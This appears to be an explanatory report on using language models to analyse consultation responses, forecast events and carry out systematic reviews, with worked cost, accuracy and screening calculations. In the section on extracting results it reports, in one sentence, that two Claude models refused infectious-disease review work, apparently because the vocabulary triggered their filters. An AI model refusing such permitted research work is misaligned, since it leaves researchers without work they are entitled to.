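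The choice should begin with the task, which here is to record whether each respondent to a consultation agrees with the proposal and which themes they raise. The British government has built a tool called Consult to do this. Its scaffold has a language model classify each response as agreeing or disagreeing, list themes, merge duplicates and match the themes to the responses, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained in May 2025. The team had first tried BERTopic, an older method of grouping texts, but users often found its topics hard to understand.

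The choice also depends on how serious an error would be. One misfiled response in 50,000 will rarely matter, but missing most of the objections from wheelchair users could lead to a bad decision, and perhaps a court case. DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that officials properly read and consider every response.

Confidentiality and permissions are simpler here. The responses contain medical details, so as few people and companies as possible should hold them. The task needs no internet searches, so whichever model the authority chooses should only read the responses and return labels.

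An authority might get most of the privacy of its own server, without having to maintain one, by using a hosted system whose supplier agrees not to view or train on its data. Consult, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a cloud environment provided by the Cabinet Office, and DSIT say that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could see the data or train on it. The authority would still be relying on the supplier to keep its promises, but a badly maintained server of its own could be easier to break into.

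An older model may well be good enough. The late-2024 version of GPT-4o scores only 129 on Epoch AI's index, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 141. Consult still produced respectable results on real consultations. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking them. Older methods often relied on consultants and could cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

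Consult's accuracy is harder to judge. In DSIT's early test, two policy advisers and the tool each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. The tool matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers. It matched the senior adviser about 85% of the time on whether people agreed with the proposal, much like the two advisers.

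In the water review, Consult appeared to label themes better than people did. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a labeller misses themes or adds wrong ones, were 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers. The groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government also announced that Consult had agreed with at least one of the groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups had agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had only one.

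The F1 scores have a problem too, because the reviewers had seen the tool's themes and were correcting them. In a larger study for the Department for Work and Pensions, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. It again found that the tool agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with one another, but they too were editing its work. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a different tool and includes a blind test, which doesn't rely on people who have seen the AI's answers. It also checks whether the tool is less accurate for particular social groups. Google, whose Gemini models power that tool, cites accuracy of "up to 90%" on various measures, but this is the best result, so a buyer can't tell from it what accuracy is typical.

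The health authority should therefore run its own blind trial. Suppose its staff label 600 responses from past consultations before either model processes them. The older model correctly identifies whether the writer agreed in 85% of cases and the frontier model in 91%. With 600 responses, chance could plausibly shift that six-point difference by almost four points in either direction. With 200, chance could shift it by more than six points, so the authority couldn't be confident that the frontier model was better.

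The table applies those accuracy rates to all 50,000 responses. It assumes that staff then check each model's 10,000 least confident labels, at one minute per label and £30 an hour, and that these labels contain 60% of the errors. The costs are also assumptions.

| | Older model, self-run | Frontier model, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | £300 | £1,200 |
| Installation, security and contracts | £4,000 | £1,000 |
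| Checking by staff | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| **Total cost** | **£9,300** | **£7,200** |
| Responses misread before checking | 7,500 | 4,500 |
| Responses misread after checking | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Who holds the responses | The authority | The authority and its supplier |

The model with the lower computing cost is more expensive overall, because most of the money goes on people. With the set-up already paid for, the next consultation would cost £5,300 using the self-run model and £6,200 using the hosted one. Calibration also matters more than the price of computing. If the older model's confidence scores were useless, the 10,000 checked responses would contain only a fifth of its errors, and the other 6,000 errors would remain.

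For this first consultation, running a model itself costs the authority £2,100 more and leaves 1,200 more responses misread. If a leak would cost £2 million, reducing the chance of one by about a tenth of a percentage point would cover the extra cost. That reduction could be reason enough to accept the additional errors if they are spread across patient groups. If the trial showed that they fell mainly on one group, the authority would do better to use the frontier model in a protected government cloud or have staff read that group's responses.

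The authority will need to repeat the trial whenever the model changes. A supplier can alter or retire a hosted model, while an open-weight model stays the same as long as the authority keeps its copy. Moving that copy to a different hosting company can still change its results. The authority can reuse its 600 labelled responses each time if it keeps them private. If a new version scores 88% where the old one scored 91%, the drop could be due to chance, so staff should read the responses that the two versions label differently before deciding whether to switch.

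## Forecasting with AI

The health authority had to label 600 responses by hand before it could compare two models. Forecasters can often skip this labelling, because they can score predictions against what eventually happens. Researchers can score predictions of research results in the same way.

### From a question to a probability

Suppose the education ministry wants to know whether it could find enough tutors for a new programme. "Enough" is too vague to score. A resolvable question specifies the quantity, the deadline and the source used to determine the answer. For example, will tutoring firms fill at least 1,800 of the 2,000 posts by 31 January 2028, according to their returns to the ministry? The question should also state how it will be resolved if the ministry cancels the programme. Even a precise question can fail to measure what the ministry cares about, since firms could meet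 the target with tutors who leave in February.

Next, the scaffold searches for evidence and records the date of each item. Bots have sometimes treated an open question as settled and given a near-certain answer, an error that checking dates can catch. In the tests reviewed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, systems did better when they chose each search based on previous results than when they searched only once. In one live test, removing search made a system's score 3.6 times worse.

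The system then looks for a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. If 9 of 20 comparable recruitment drives met their targets, 45% is a sensible starting point. But if only six of those drives were for school staff and four of those six met their targets, the narrower comparison gives 67%. Someone has to decide which comparison fits better, then adjust for what is new, such as higher pay.

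Most good systems produce several forecasts for each question. Metaculus runs its own bots on a prompt of about 30 lines that tells the model to consider the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before it gives a probability. Each bot runs the prompt five times. If five runs on the tutoring question gave 48%, 52%, 55%, 60% and 95%, their mean would be 62% and their median, the middle value, would be 55%. The median is safer if the 95% came from a run that mistook a target for a result, but worse if that run was the only one to find the crucial document. Some systems therefore have another model compare the runs' reasoning and search again where they disagree.

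The last step before scoring corrects calibration. Platt scaling, a common method, works on log-odds, which are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a probability p:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

Developers choose the values of a and b that give the best scores on questions that have already resolved. If a system has been overconfident, b will be below 1. For example, with a = 0 and b = 0.7, a 90% forecast becomes 82% and a 10% forecast becomes 18%.

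### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table shows the scores when a person gives an event a 60% chance and a model gives it 80%.

| Forecast | Score if the event occurs | Score if it does not |
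|---|---|---|
| Person: 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Model: 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average of the two: 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The model's extra confidence improves its score if the event occurs, but worsens it by more if the event doesn't. On this question, the average forecast never beats the better of the two, but it beats their average score (0.10 if the event occurs, 0.50 if it doesn't) by 0.01 in both cases. For any two forecasts, that advantage is a quarter of the squared gap between them. Averaging therefore protects a user who can't tell in advance which forecaster is better.

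A single outcome can't show whose probability was closer to the truth. If the real chance is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p equals q, so giving an honest probability is the best strategy. The second part is luck. If the real chance here were 70%, the expected score would be 0.22 for both the person and the model, and 0.21 for their average. Detecting that difference with much confidence would take more than 300 similar questions.

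Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 bot tournament resolved as Yes. A bot that answered 33% every time would have been calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22, but its forecasts wouldn't have shown which events were more likely than others.

The improvement from Platt scaling is modest. On two earlier Metaculus tournaments it lowered the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

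Metaculus ranks tournament entrants with a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes severely. Raising a forecast from 97% to 99.9% gains about 3 points if the event occurs and loses about 340 if it does not. This probably explains why 38% of the winning bot-makers in autumn 2025 set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts.

### Early experiments

In 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a system that follows most of these steps, using versions of GPT-4 to search for news, summarise it and make several forecasts. They tested it on questions that opened after the models' training data ended. Its forecasts were generally a little less accurate than the combined forecasts of people on competitive platforms.

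That year, Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether people forecast better with a model's help. They gave some of their 991 participants an assistant told to follow the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. Others got an assistant told to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group used a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Participants with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant were 24–28% more accurate than the control group.

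Oddly, the bad adviser helped about as much as the good one, largely because of one unusual question. Without that question, the good adviser helped much more, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. The trial is fair evidence that an assistant can help people forecast, but weak evidence about which kind of advice helps. It does not show that people gain as much from AI in other kinds of work.

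### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting accuracy. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, and its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better).

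By July 2026 several systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several models to write sub-questions, search and forecast, and another to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The differences between the systems and the superforecasters were small enough to be due to chance, but this does not establish that they are equally skilled.

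The human forecasts were also two years old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the forecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and seldom updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

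In a more recent comparison, ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters, chosen for their track records, answered 99 questions between January and April 2026. Bots also answered these questions, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the combined forecast of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question lower than the Pros' combined forecast. This is equivalent to the bots giving a 79% probability to an outcome that happened when the Pros gave it 80%. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points per question, equivalent to the bots giving that outcome between 65% and 66%.

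The plausible range for the latest gap was from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Nine of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot. According to Metaculus, the Pro team also did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Bots also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and luck affects the result of any single contest. These results suggest that leading AI systems are about as good as top human forecasters on questions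 that resolve within a few months, but don't yet show that the systems are better.

### Results from older and smaller models

The spring tournament also tested older models. Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt, mostly with different models, and scored them against one another. A bot using OpenAI's o3, by then almost a year old, averaged 8.5 points per question, against 8.6 for one using the newer GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. A bot using DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, averaged 7.2. The best bot used GPT-5.1 and averaged 11.3 with more computing for reasoning, against 4.6 for the same model at its standard setting. More reasoning raised the score in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared. An organisation may therefore gain more by having an older model reason for longer than by switching to a newer one.

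The outside bots near the top used stronger models. Nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, a leading model that spring. By late 2026 newer models had overtaken it, so a team may no longer need a frontier model to forecast at close to Pro level on short-range questions, though it would still need a good scaffold. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) warns that prompting alone can't make a weaker model perform at frontier level.

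Extra training on resolved questions can help smaller models too. Foresight-32B, an open-weight model that Lightning Rod trained to forecast, scored 0.179 on past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training (lower is better). After training by Mantic, a British startup, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but only in an experiment on past questions. Such models are cheap to run, but their background knowledge goes out of date. In one test, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years, and access to search recovered only part of the loss.

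### Why a good score can mislead

Many claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. Backtesting is quick, but the answer can leak into the test through the model's training text or through a search result with the wrong date. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't prevent this. In one 2024 test on 177 past questions, a model scored 0.0934 against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The researchers had recalibrated the model's forecasts but not the crowd's, and without that step the model scored 0.0999. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. ForecastBench and Metaculus largely avoid leaks by asking only about events that haven't happened yet.

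Live questions can still be too easy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that about half of the market questions on ForecastBench had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The benchmark also gives entrants an earlier market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench's market questions by simply copying the market price. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own basic models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly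 beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A high score on these questions can therefore reflect the accuracy of the market price more than the forecaster's skill.

Correlated errors limit how much averaging more forecasts improves accuracy. If n forecasts are unbiased and equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the expected squared error of their average is r + (1 − r) ÷ n times that of a single forecast. Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors would therefore remove 90% of the expected squared error. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for repeated runs of one model, it would remove only 18%.

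Some developers therefore add a model whose mistakes differ from the others'. In the spring tournament, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Shared mistakes become a public risk if ministries, banks and newspapers all rely on one company's forecasts, because they could all make the same mistake at once.

Long-range forecasts are harder to check. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the benchmark's resolved questions were mostly those with the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus Cup covers only four months. A forecaster at Mantic thinks human judgement is still better than AI for forecasts years ahead, but AI forecasters are too new for a proper test. A forecast of the tutoring programme's effect on exam results in 2032 would fall in this untested range.

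### Rare and unprecedented events

Advocates of large automated forecasting systems argue that models could eventually write the questions, gather data, email experts, forecast and judge the outcomes. They expect that other software could consult such a system at any time, for example about a late project or an unusual insurance claim, and that leaders would make fewer foreseeable mistakes. The system might also settle vague questions. People could agree in advance, for example, that a project counts as a failure if a named system's average judgement over 20 runs is that it failed. Some advocates also hope that developers would use the forecasts to decide whether to keep improving the systems, and would stop if the work looked harmful, though nothing would force them to.

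Sceptics doubt that AI forecasting would work when success depends on an idea nobody has had before. One sceptic imagines a government that has failed for 20 years to get another country to sign an agreement. A forecast puts the chance of success at 10%. A new ambassador then wins the agreement by meeting every member of that country's parliament, which nobody had tried. The forecast may have been reasonable, but anyone who treated it as a limit on what was possible would have given up. An AI system could evaluate the ambassador's plan once somebody proposed it, but it's less clear that the system would have thought of the plan itself.

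Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The post counts among the failures that they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 2026. Perhaps base rates mislead forecasters about a technology that keeps breaking with its past. But these forecasts all depend on the same trend, so the errors may amount to one large mistake rather than many separate ones. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because it raises all its estimates without working out what that progress would lead to.

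Ordinary scores are also a poor measure of how well a forecaster estimates small risks. If a disaster has a 3% chance and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. That threefold difference may matter a great deal to a planner deciding whether to pay for protection, and good results on everyday questions don't show whether the forecaster's estimate of a small risk is accurate.

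### Tools for strategic awareness

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools built around these abilities. "Ambient superforecasting" would make a probability as easy to get as a search result. A user could ask how good British AI will be in two years, and the tool would turn that into several precise questions, forecast each one and explain how the answers might not match what the user meant to ask. It could also warn users about subjects it had forecast poorly in the past. Forethought considers a basic version already feasible, but notes that base rates are least useful for some of the most important questions.

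The second tool would explore scenarios. A user would describe a situation and a possible action, and the software would identify the main actors, have models play them, and use another model as "game master" to decide the results of their choices. It would run the scenario hundreds of times and report which events most often changed the outcome. This could reveal possibilities that planners had overlooked. Any percentages it reported would deserve less trust, because a bias in the game master would affect every run, and nobody could check a scenario about 2030 before 2030.

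The third tool would analyse publicly available information about the present, which intelligence analysts call open-source intelligence. A reader could select a company's announcement and see several explanations for it, with the evidence for each. Forethought worry that the tool might present guesses too confidently, and that people would have more reason to hide information from it. They also expect all three tools to help schemers as well as the public. They tentatively think the benefits would be greater if many people had access.

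### Turning a decision into forecasts

An accurate forecast can still be useless to the person making the decision. Companies have tried internal prediction markets and often abandoned them because questions were hard to write, the markets were expensive to run and the forecasts caused friction among staff. AI can remove some of the expense. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, according to one founder quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic has also worked for the British government. No study covered by *AI forecasting in 2026* had tested bots on an organisation's internal questions with its private data.

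*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, points out that decision-makers rarely know how to use the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know the reasons for the forecast and what would change it.

Conditional forecasts come closer to what decision-makers need. An education ministry would list its options, choose an outcome it cares about and ask one question for each option. For example, it could ask whether at least 75% of eleven-year-olds will reach the expected standard in mathematics in summer 2028 if it funds tutoring by 1 March 2027, and whether they will if it does not. It could ask the same question about teacher training, and add others about cost or staff turnover.

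Suppose the forecast chance of success is 46% with tutoring and 34% without. Tutoring might still have no effect, despite the 12-percentage-point difference. Suppose good and tight budget years are equally likely, and the ministry funds tutoring in 80% of good years and 20% of tight ones. If schools also do better in good years for other reasons, those reasons could explain the whole difference.

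| | Chance of reaching the target with tutoring | Chance without tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Good budget year | 50% | 50% |
| Tight budget year | 30% | 30% |
| Both kinds of year together | 46% | 34% |

Every figure in the bottom row is a correct conditional forecast. The gap appears because the ministry is more likely to fund tutoring when its budget is good. The ministry can remove the gap by asking for separate forecasts for each kind of year, or by telling the system what it already knows about the budget. Other hidden influences, such as a new curriculum, may remain. AI can consider many of them at once. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team, but someone still has to include the right factors. Choosing schools for tutoring by lottery would measure its effect more dependably, because budgets and other differences between schools could not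 then influence the choice.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If the ministry funds tutoring, nobody will see what would have happened without it, so that half of the forecast never resolves. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. About a year later, the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

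The institute is testing models' forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then compare the forecasts with both outcomes. It is uncertain how far success in the game would carry over to a ministry, which can't rerun a school year with a different policy.

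## Gathering and checking research evidence

A forecaster who begins with a base rate needs to know what happened in past cases. For the education ministry, most of that evidence is in published studies of tutoring. A systematic review gathers such studies using rules the reviewers set in advance, so another team could repeat the work. The reviewers choose a question, search for papers, discard the irrelevant ones, extract the results, judge the quality of each study and combine what remains. Many reviews take more than a year. Language models can now attempt every step, and some systems finish in hours.

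Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and three similar organisations have set conditions for using AI in reviews. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a machine-learning method, the organisations ask reviewers to stay responsible for the result, report what the AI did and show that it has not made the review less rigorous.

### Question, rules and search

The ministry might ask whether one-to-one tutoring raises mathematics scores among pupils aged 5 to 11, compared with ordinary lessons. It would need inclusion rules to decide which study designs and tests count, and whether to include studies where a tutor teaches two pupils at once. A model can draft the rules and look for cases they don't settle. People should make the choices before seeing any results, because the right choices depend on what the ministry plans to do with the answer. A team that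 decides whether to include pairs of pupils after reading the studies may unintentionally pick the rule that gives the answer it prefers.

Some software is designed to follow this order. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a set of agents that first write down the objective, treatment and control conditions, eligibility rules, outcomes and analysis plan. The system also stores every later decision, so reviewers can inspect the record or override a choice.

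A model can suggest search terms the analysts might not think of, such as "supplementary instruction", and write queries for several databases. The analysts can check whether the queries find studies they already know to be relevant, perhaps from an older review. If the search misses many of those, it is probably missing others too, and no later step can recover them.

AI reviews can also miss evidence when the software cannot obtain the papers. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) presents AgentSLR, a university-led test of AI on reviews of dangerous diseases. Its software could obtain open-access copies of only about 27% of the articles that human reviewers had screened. The models did about as well on a sample of paywalled articles as on open-access ones, but a ministry that relied on free papers could leave out most of the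 evidence.

### Screening 10,000 abstracts

Screeners read titles and abstracts to decide which papers deserve a full reading. Their sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant papers they keep, and their specificity is the share of irrelevant papers they reject.

Suppose the ministry's search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant, and a tool screens them with 96% sensitivity and 93% specificity.

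| | Tool keeps | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 192 | 8 | 200 |
| Irrelevant | 686 | 9,114 | 9,800 |
| Total | 878 | 9,122 | 10,000 |

With the tool, people read 878 abstracts instead of 10,000, and about 22% of the 878 are relevant. On a test set split evenly between relevant and irrelevant papers, 93% of what the tool kept would be relevant, so buyers should ask how a developer put together its test set. If the search had found only 90% of the relevant papers that exist, the review would miss another 22 in addition to the 8 the tool wrongly rejected.

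*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint by the developers of otto-SR, reports that the system achieved 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity on 32,357 records from five reviews. Graduate-level researchers had nearly the same specificity but only 81.7% sensitivity. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released the system to the public as of 2026, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes another automated system, notes that the otto-SR evaluation used a language model as a judge and did not report costs. It also acknowledges that there is evidence that otto-SR works, but not yet that meta-pipe does.

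Researchers who test other companies' models have found both better and worse results. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 23 Cochrane reviews. The best sensitivity was 100% for a model and 77.5% for a person. This comparison favours the models, because the 100% is the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, measured on the same 800 records used to choose among them.

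AgentSLR found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b kept 81% of the articles that experts had included when it screened both the abstracts and the full texts. That share rose to 92% when people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts. The share was 89% when the model skipped the abstracts and screened every full text, but more irrelevant articles got through, and the cost of converting the documents to text rose from $37 to $303.

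The subjects, models and stages differ, so 81% does not refute otto-SR's 96.7%. But the ministry can't assume a tool will miss only 8 papers in 200, because at 81% it would miss 38.

### When eight missing papers change the answer

How much the missing papers matter depends on how much weight they would have carried and how different their results are:

change in average = missing papers' share of the weight × (their average result − the average of the papers found)

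Suppose all 200 papers carry equal weight and the 192 that were found show an average gain of 0.20 standard deviations, a common unit for comparing different tests. If the 8 missing papers showed no gain, including them would lower the average by 4%, to about 0.19, which would not change the ministry's decision.

The ministry may also want to know whether tutoring helps children who are still learning the national language, a question that perhaps 20 of the papers address. If the tool found 12 of these papers, with an average gain of 0.15, and missed 8 with an average loss of 0.10, the average across all 20 would be a gain of 0.05. A ministry that required a gain of at least 0.10 would have funded the programme by mistake.

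Misses can cluster like this because the tool tends to repeat the same error. It may reject abstracts that call tutoring something else, or that mention it only in the last line. A single missing paper can also matter a great deal if it reports the largest trial, or if the review contains the claim that no study has found any harm.

### Auditing the rejected abstracts

The ministry could have people check a random sample of the 9,122 rejected abstracts. Relevant papers are so rare among them that a sample could easily contain none even if some had been wrongly rejected. The table shows what the ministry could conclude, with 95% confidence, if the readers found no relevant papers.

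| Rejected abstracts read | Relevant papers that could still be missing | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Chance of a clean sample if 8 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 89 | 68% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 88% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 7 | 96% | 4% |

A sample of 300 abstracts would be enough to detect a tool that was failing badly, but not to confirm 96% sensitivity. That would take about 3,000 abstracts, more than three times as many as the tool left for people to read. The people checking them would also have to recognise every relevant paper, and human screeners often miss some.

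The ministry can get more from its readers' time by combining methods. It can have the tool rank the rejected abstracts and ask people to read the few hundred closest to the cut-off, where misses are most likely. It can also check whether the tool kept the studies listed in earlier reviews, and follow the references in the papers it kept. A small random sample is still worth reading, because the other checks tend to find papers that resemble the ones already found. If readers find a missed paper, they should work out why the tool rejected it and search the other rejected abstracts for papers with the same feature.

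### Extracting results and judging quality

Extraction means copying each study's design, numbers and results into a common table. Otto-SR's developers report 93.1% accuracy on 4,495 data points, against 79.7% for human researchers. In AgentSLR, the best of five models averaged an F1 score of only 0.67 for the contents of individual fields (1 would be perfect). The models were better at detecting that an article contained a certain kind of data than at recording the data correctly. Epidemiology is a hard case because one article may give the same quantity separately by age, region and severity.

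Six epidemiologists also checked a sample of gpt-oss-120b's work. They judged 77–83% of individual fields correct, but considered 60% of the records about mathematical models of disease irrelevant. The model repeatedly failed to separate an article's new findings from earlier work it cited.

The same mistake would be easy to make with tutoring. A paper's introduction might mention that an earlier trial raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations. If the model records this as the paper's own result, the ministry counts the earlier trial twice. Software that checks whether the supporting sentence appears in the paper would miss the error. Reviewers can also double-count when one study produces several reports, according to *MetaRigor* (2026), a benchmark built from 102 published reviews.

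People should therefore check every number that enters the final calculation, in its context. Checking 40 studies with five numbers each takes ten hours at three minutes a number. For background details, such as the year of the study, they can check a sample.

A more expensive model would still have made mistakes that needed correcting. In AgentSLR, gpt-oss-120b cost about $14 per review and averaged 0.70 across all stages, while GPT-5.2, a closed model, cost $1,348 and averaged 0.69. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored highest, averaging 0.74 for $277. Two Claude models refused the work, probably because infectious disease vocabulary triggered their filters. Newer models may extract data better. The gpt-oss-120b workflow took 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour, but the 20 hours don't include correcting its mistakes.

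Appraisal means judging whether a study's design could have distorted its result. In a tutoring trial, for example, the weakest pupils may have dropped out before the final test. A model can find the passages on randomisation and missing pupils and propose a rating. Otto-SR's ratings agreed closely with a carefully checked reference for randomised trials (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely for diagnostic test studies (0.74). One sensible arrangement is for a person and a model to rate each study separately, and for a second person to settle disagreements. Neither people nor models can tell from the paper alone whether the study was carried out as described.

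### Combining studies

A meta-analysis combines the studies' numerical results, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. A model can write the code for this, but ordinary statistical software should do the calculation, so that a statistician can check the code and get the same answer every time. Someone also has to decide whether the studies are similar enough to combine.

Otto-SR's developers used it to redo and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new evidence, the combined result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Two people checked the system's output before the final analyses, so these results don't show how well it works without human review.

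The written summary is the hardest part to trust. AgentSLR did not test report writing, and it notes that models' summaries can leave out the details that limit a finding, making it sound more general than it is. For example, a summary might report the result of a trial among volunteers in one city as "tutoring raises scores".

Smooth prose can also make weak and strong studies look equally reliable. Suppose ten sound trials of tutoring found an average gain of 0.05 and two fabricated ones reported 0.60. With equal weights, the average is 0.14, almost three times the figure from the sound trials alone. "Twelve trials show that tutoring works" would accurately describe the published papers, and every citation would lead to a real article. Fabrication has become much easier. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that language models let dishonest scientists invent text, images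 and data at unprecedented speed, and that fake papers are already obstructing systematic reviews.

Software can repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn, and again without any of the studies rated weak. Here, leaving out one fabricated trial would lower the average only to 0.10, because the other fabricated trial would still be included. Reviewers also need to look for groups of suspicious studies, check for retractions and, if the result depends on a few papers, ask the authors for their data.

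### Tracing claims to their sources

"Deep research" products usually don't follow the fixed rules of a systematic review. Readers can check the citations, but because these products seldom list everything they rejected, readers can't audit the rejected sources or estimate how much relevant work is missing.

A citation may point to a paper that does not exist, an error that has appeared even in official reports. More often, the paper exists but says something different, supports only a weaker claim or repeats a figure from another source. These errors are harder to spot. Software can look up whether a paper exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires comparing the claim with the relevant passage, which a second model can do as a first pass. Evaluations of AI research tools should report the rates of invented and misdescribed papers separately, because a tool could eliminate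 invented papers and still misdescribe real ones.

Spot checks have the same weakness here as in screening. If a report has 60 citations and a reader finds no fault in 20 chosen at random, as many as six of the remaining 40 could plausibly be wrong. It is better to start with the few citations on which the conclusion depends.

Some systems make this easier by recording how a summary was derived from its sources. *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (2025) describes InsightAgent, whose "provenance tree" lets users trace a finished review back to the evidence. Readers who follow such a trail can find misquotations, lost qualifications and numbers copied from the wrong column. They can also discover that five reports took a figure from the same survey, and so amount to one piece of evidence.

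But tracing a review's claims back to published papers won't show whether a trial was fabricated. It also won't reveal the 8 papers that the screening tool rejected, or a trial that nobody published because its result was disappointing. Two people who can see the same sources may still disagree about how much weight each deserves.

### Finding errors in published papers

Models can also look for mistakes in the sources themselves. The Black Spatula project investigates how well language models find numerical, methodological, logical and citation errors in research papers. Its name refers to a 2024 paper on flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils, which gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. This made the safety limit ten times too low, so people's estimated exposure looked close to it.

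AI models are well suited to finding numerical mistakes in papers because a person can confirm them quickly. For example, if 25 pupils each receive a whole-number score, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains an error. It is much harder to settle whether a control group was suitable, and a model's objection may be wrong.

False alarms are a serious problem when real errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones. In one user's trial, a prototype fraud detector gave a paper a 90% "retraction score" mainly because the paper's date, December 2024, was supposedly in the future. The reasons for a warning are more useful than the score because an author or editor can check them.

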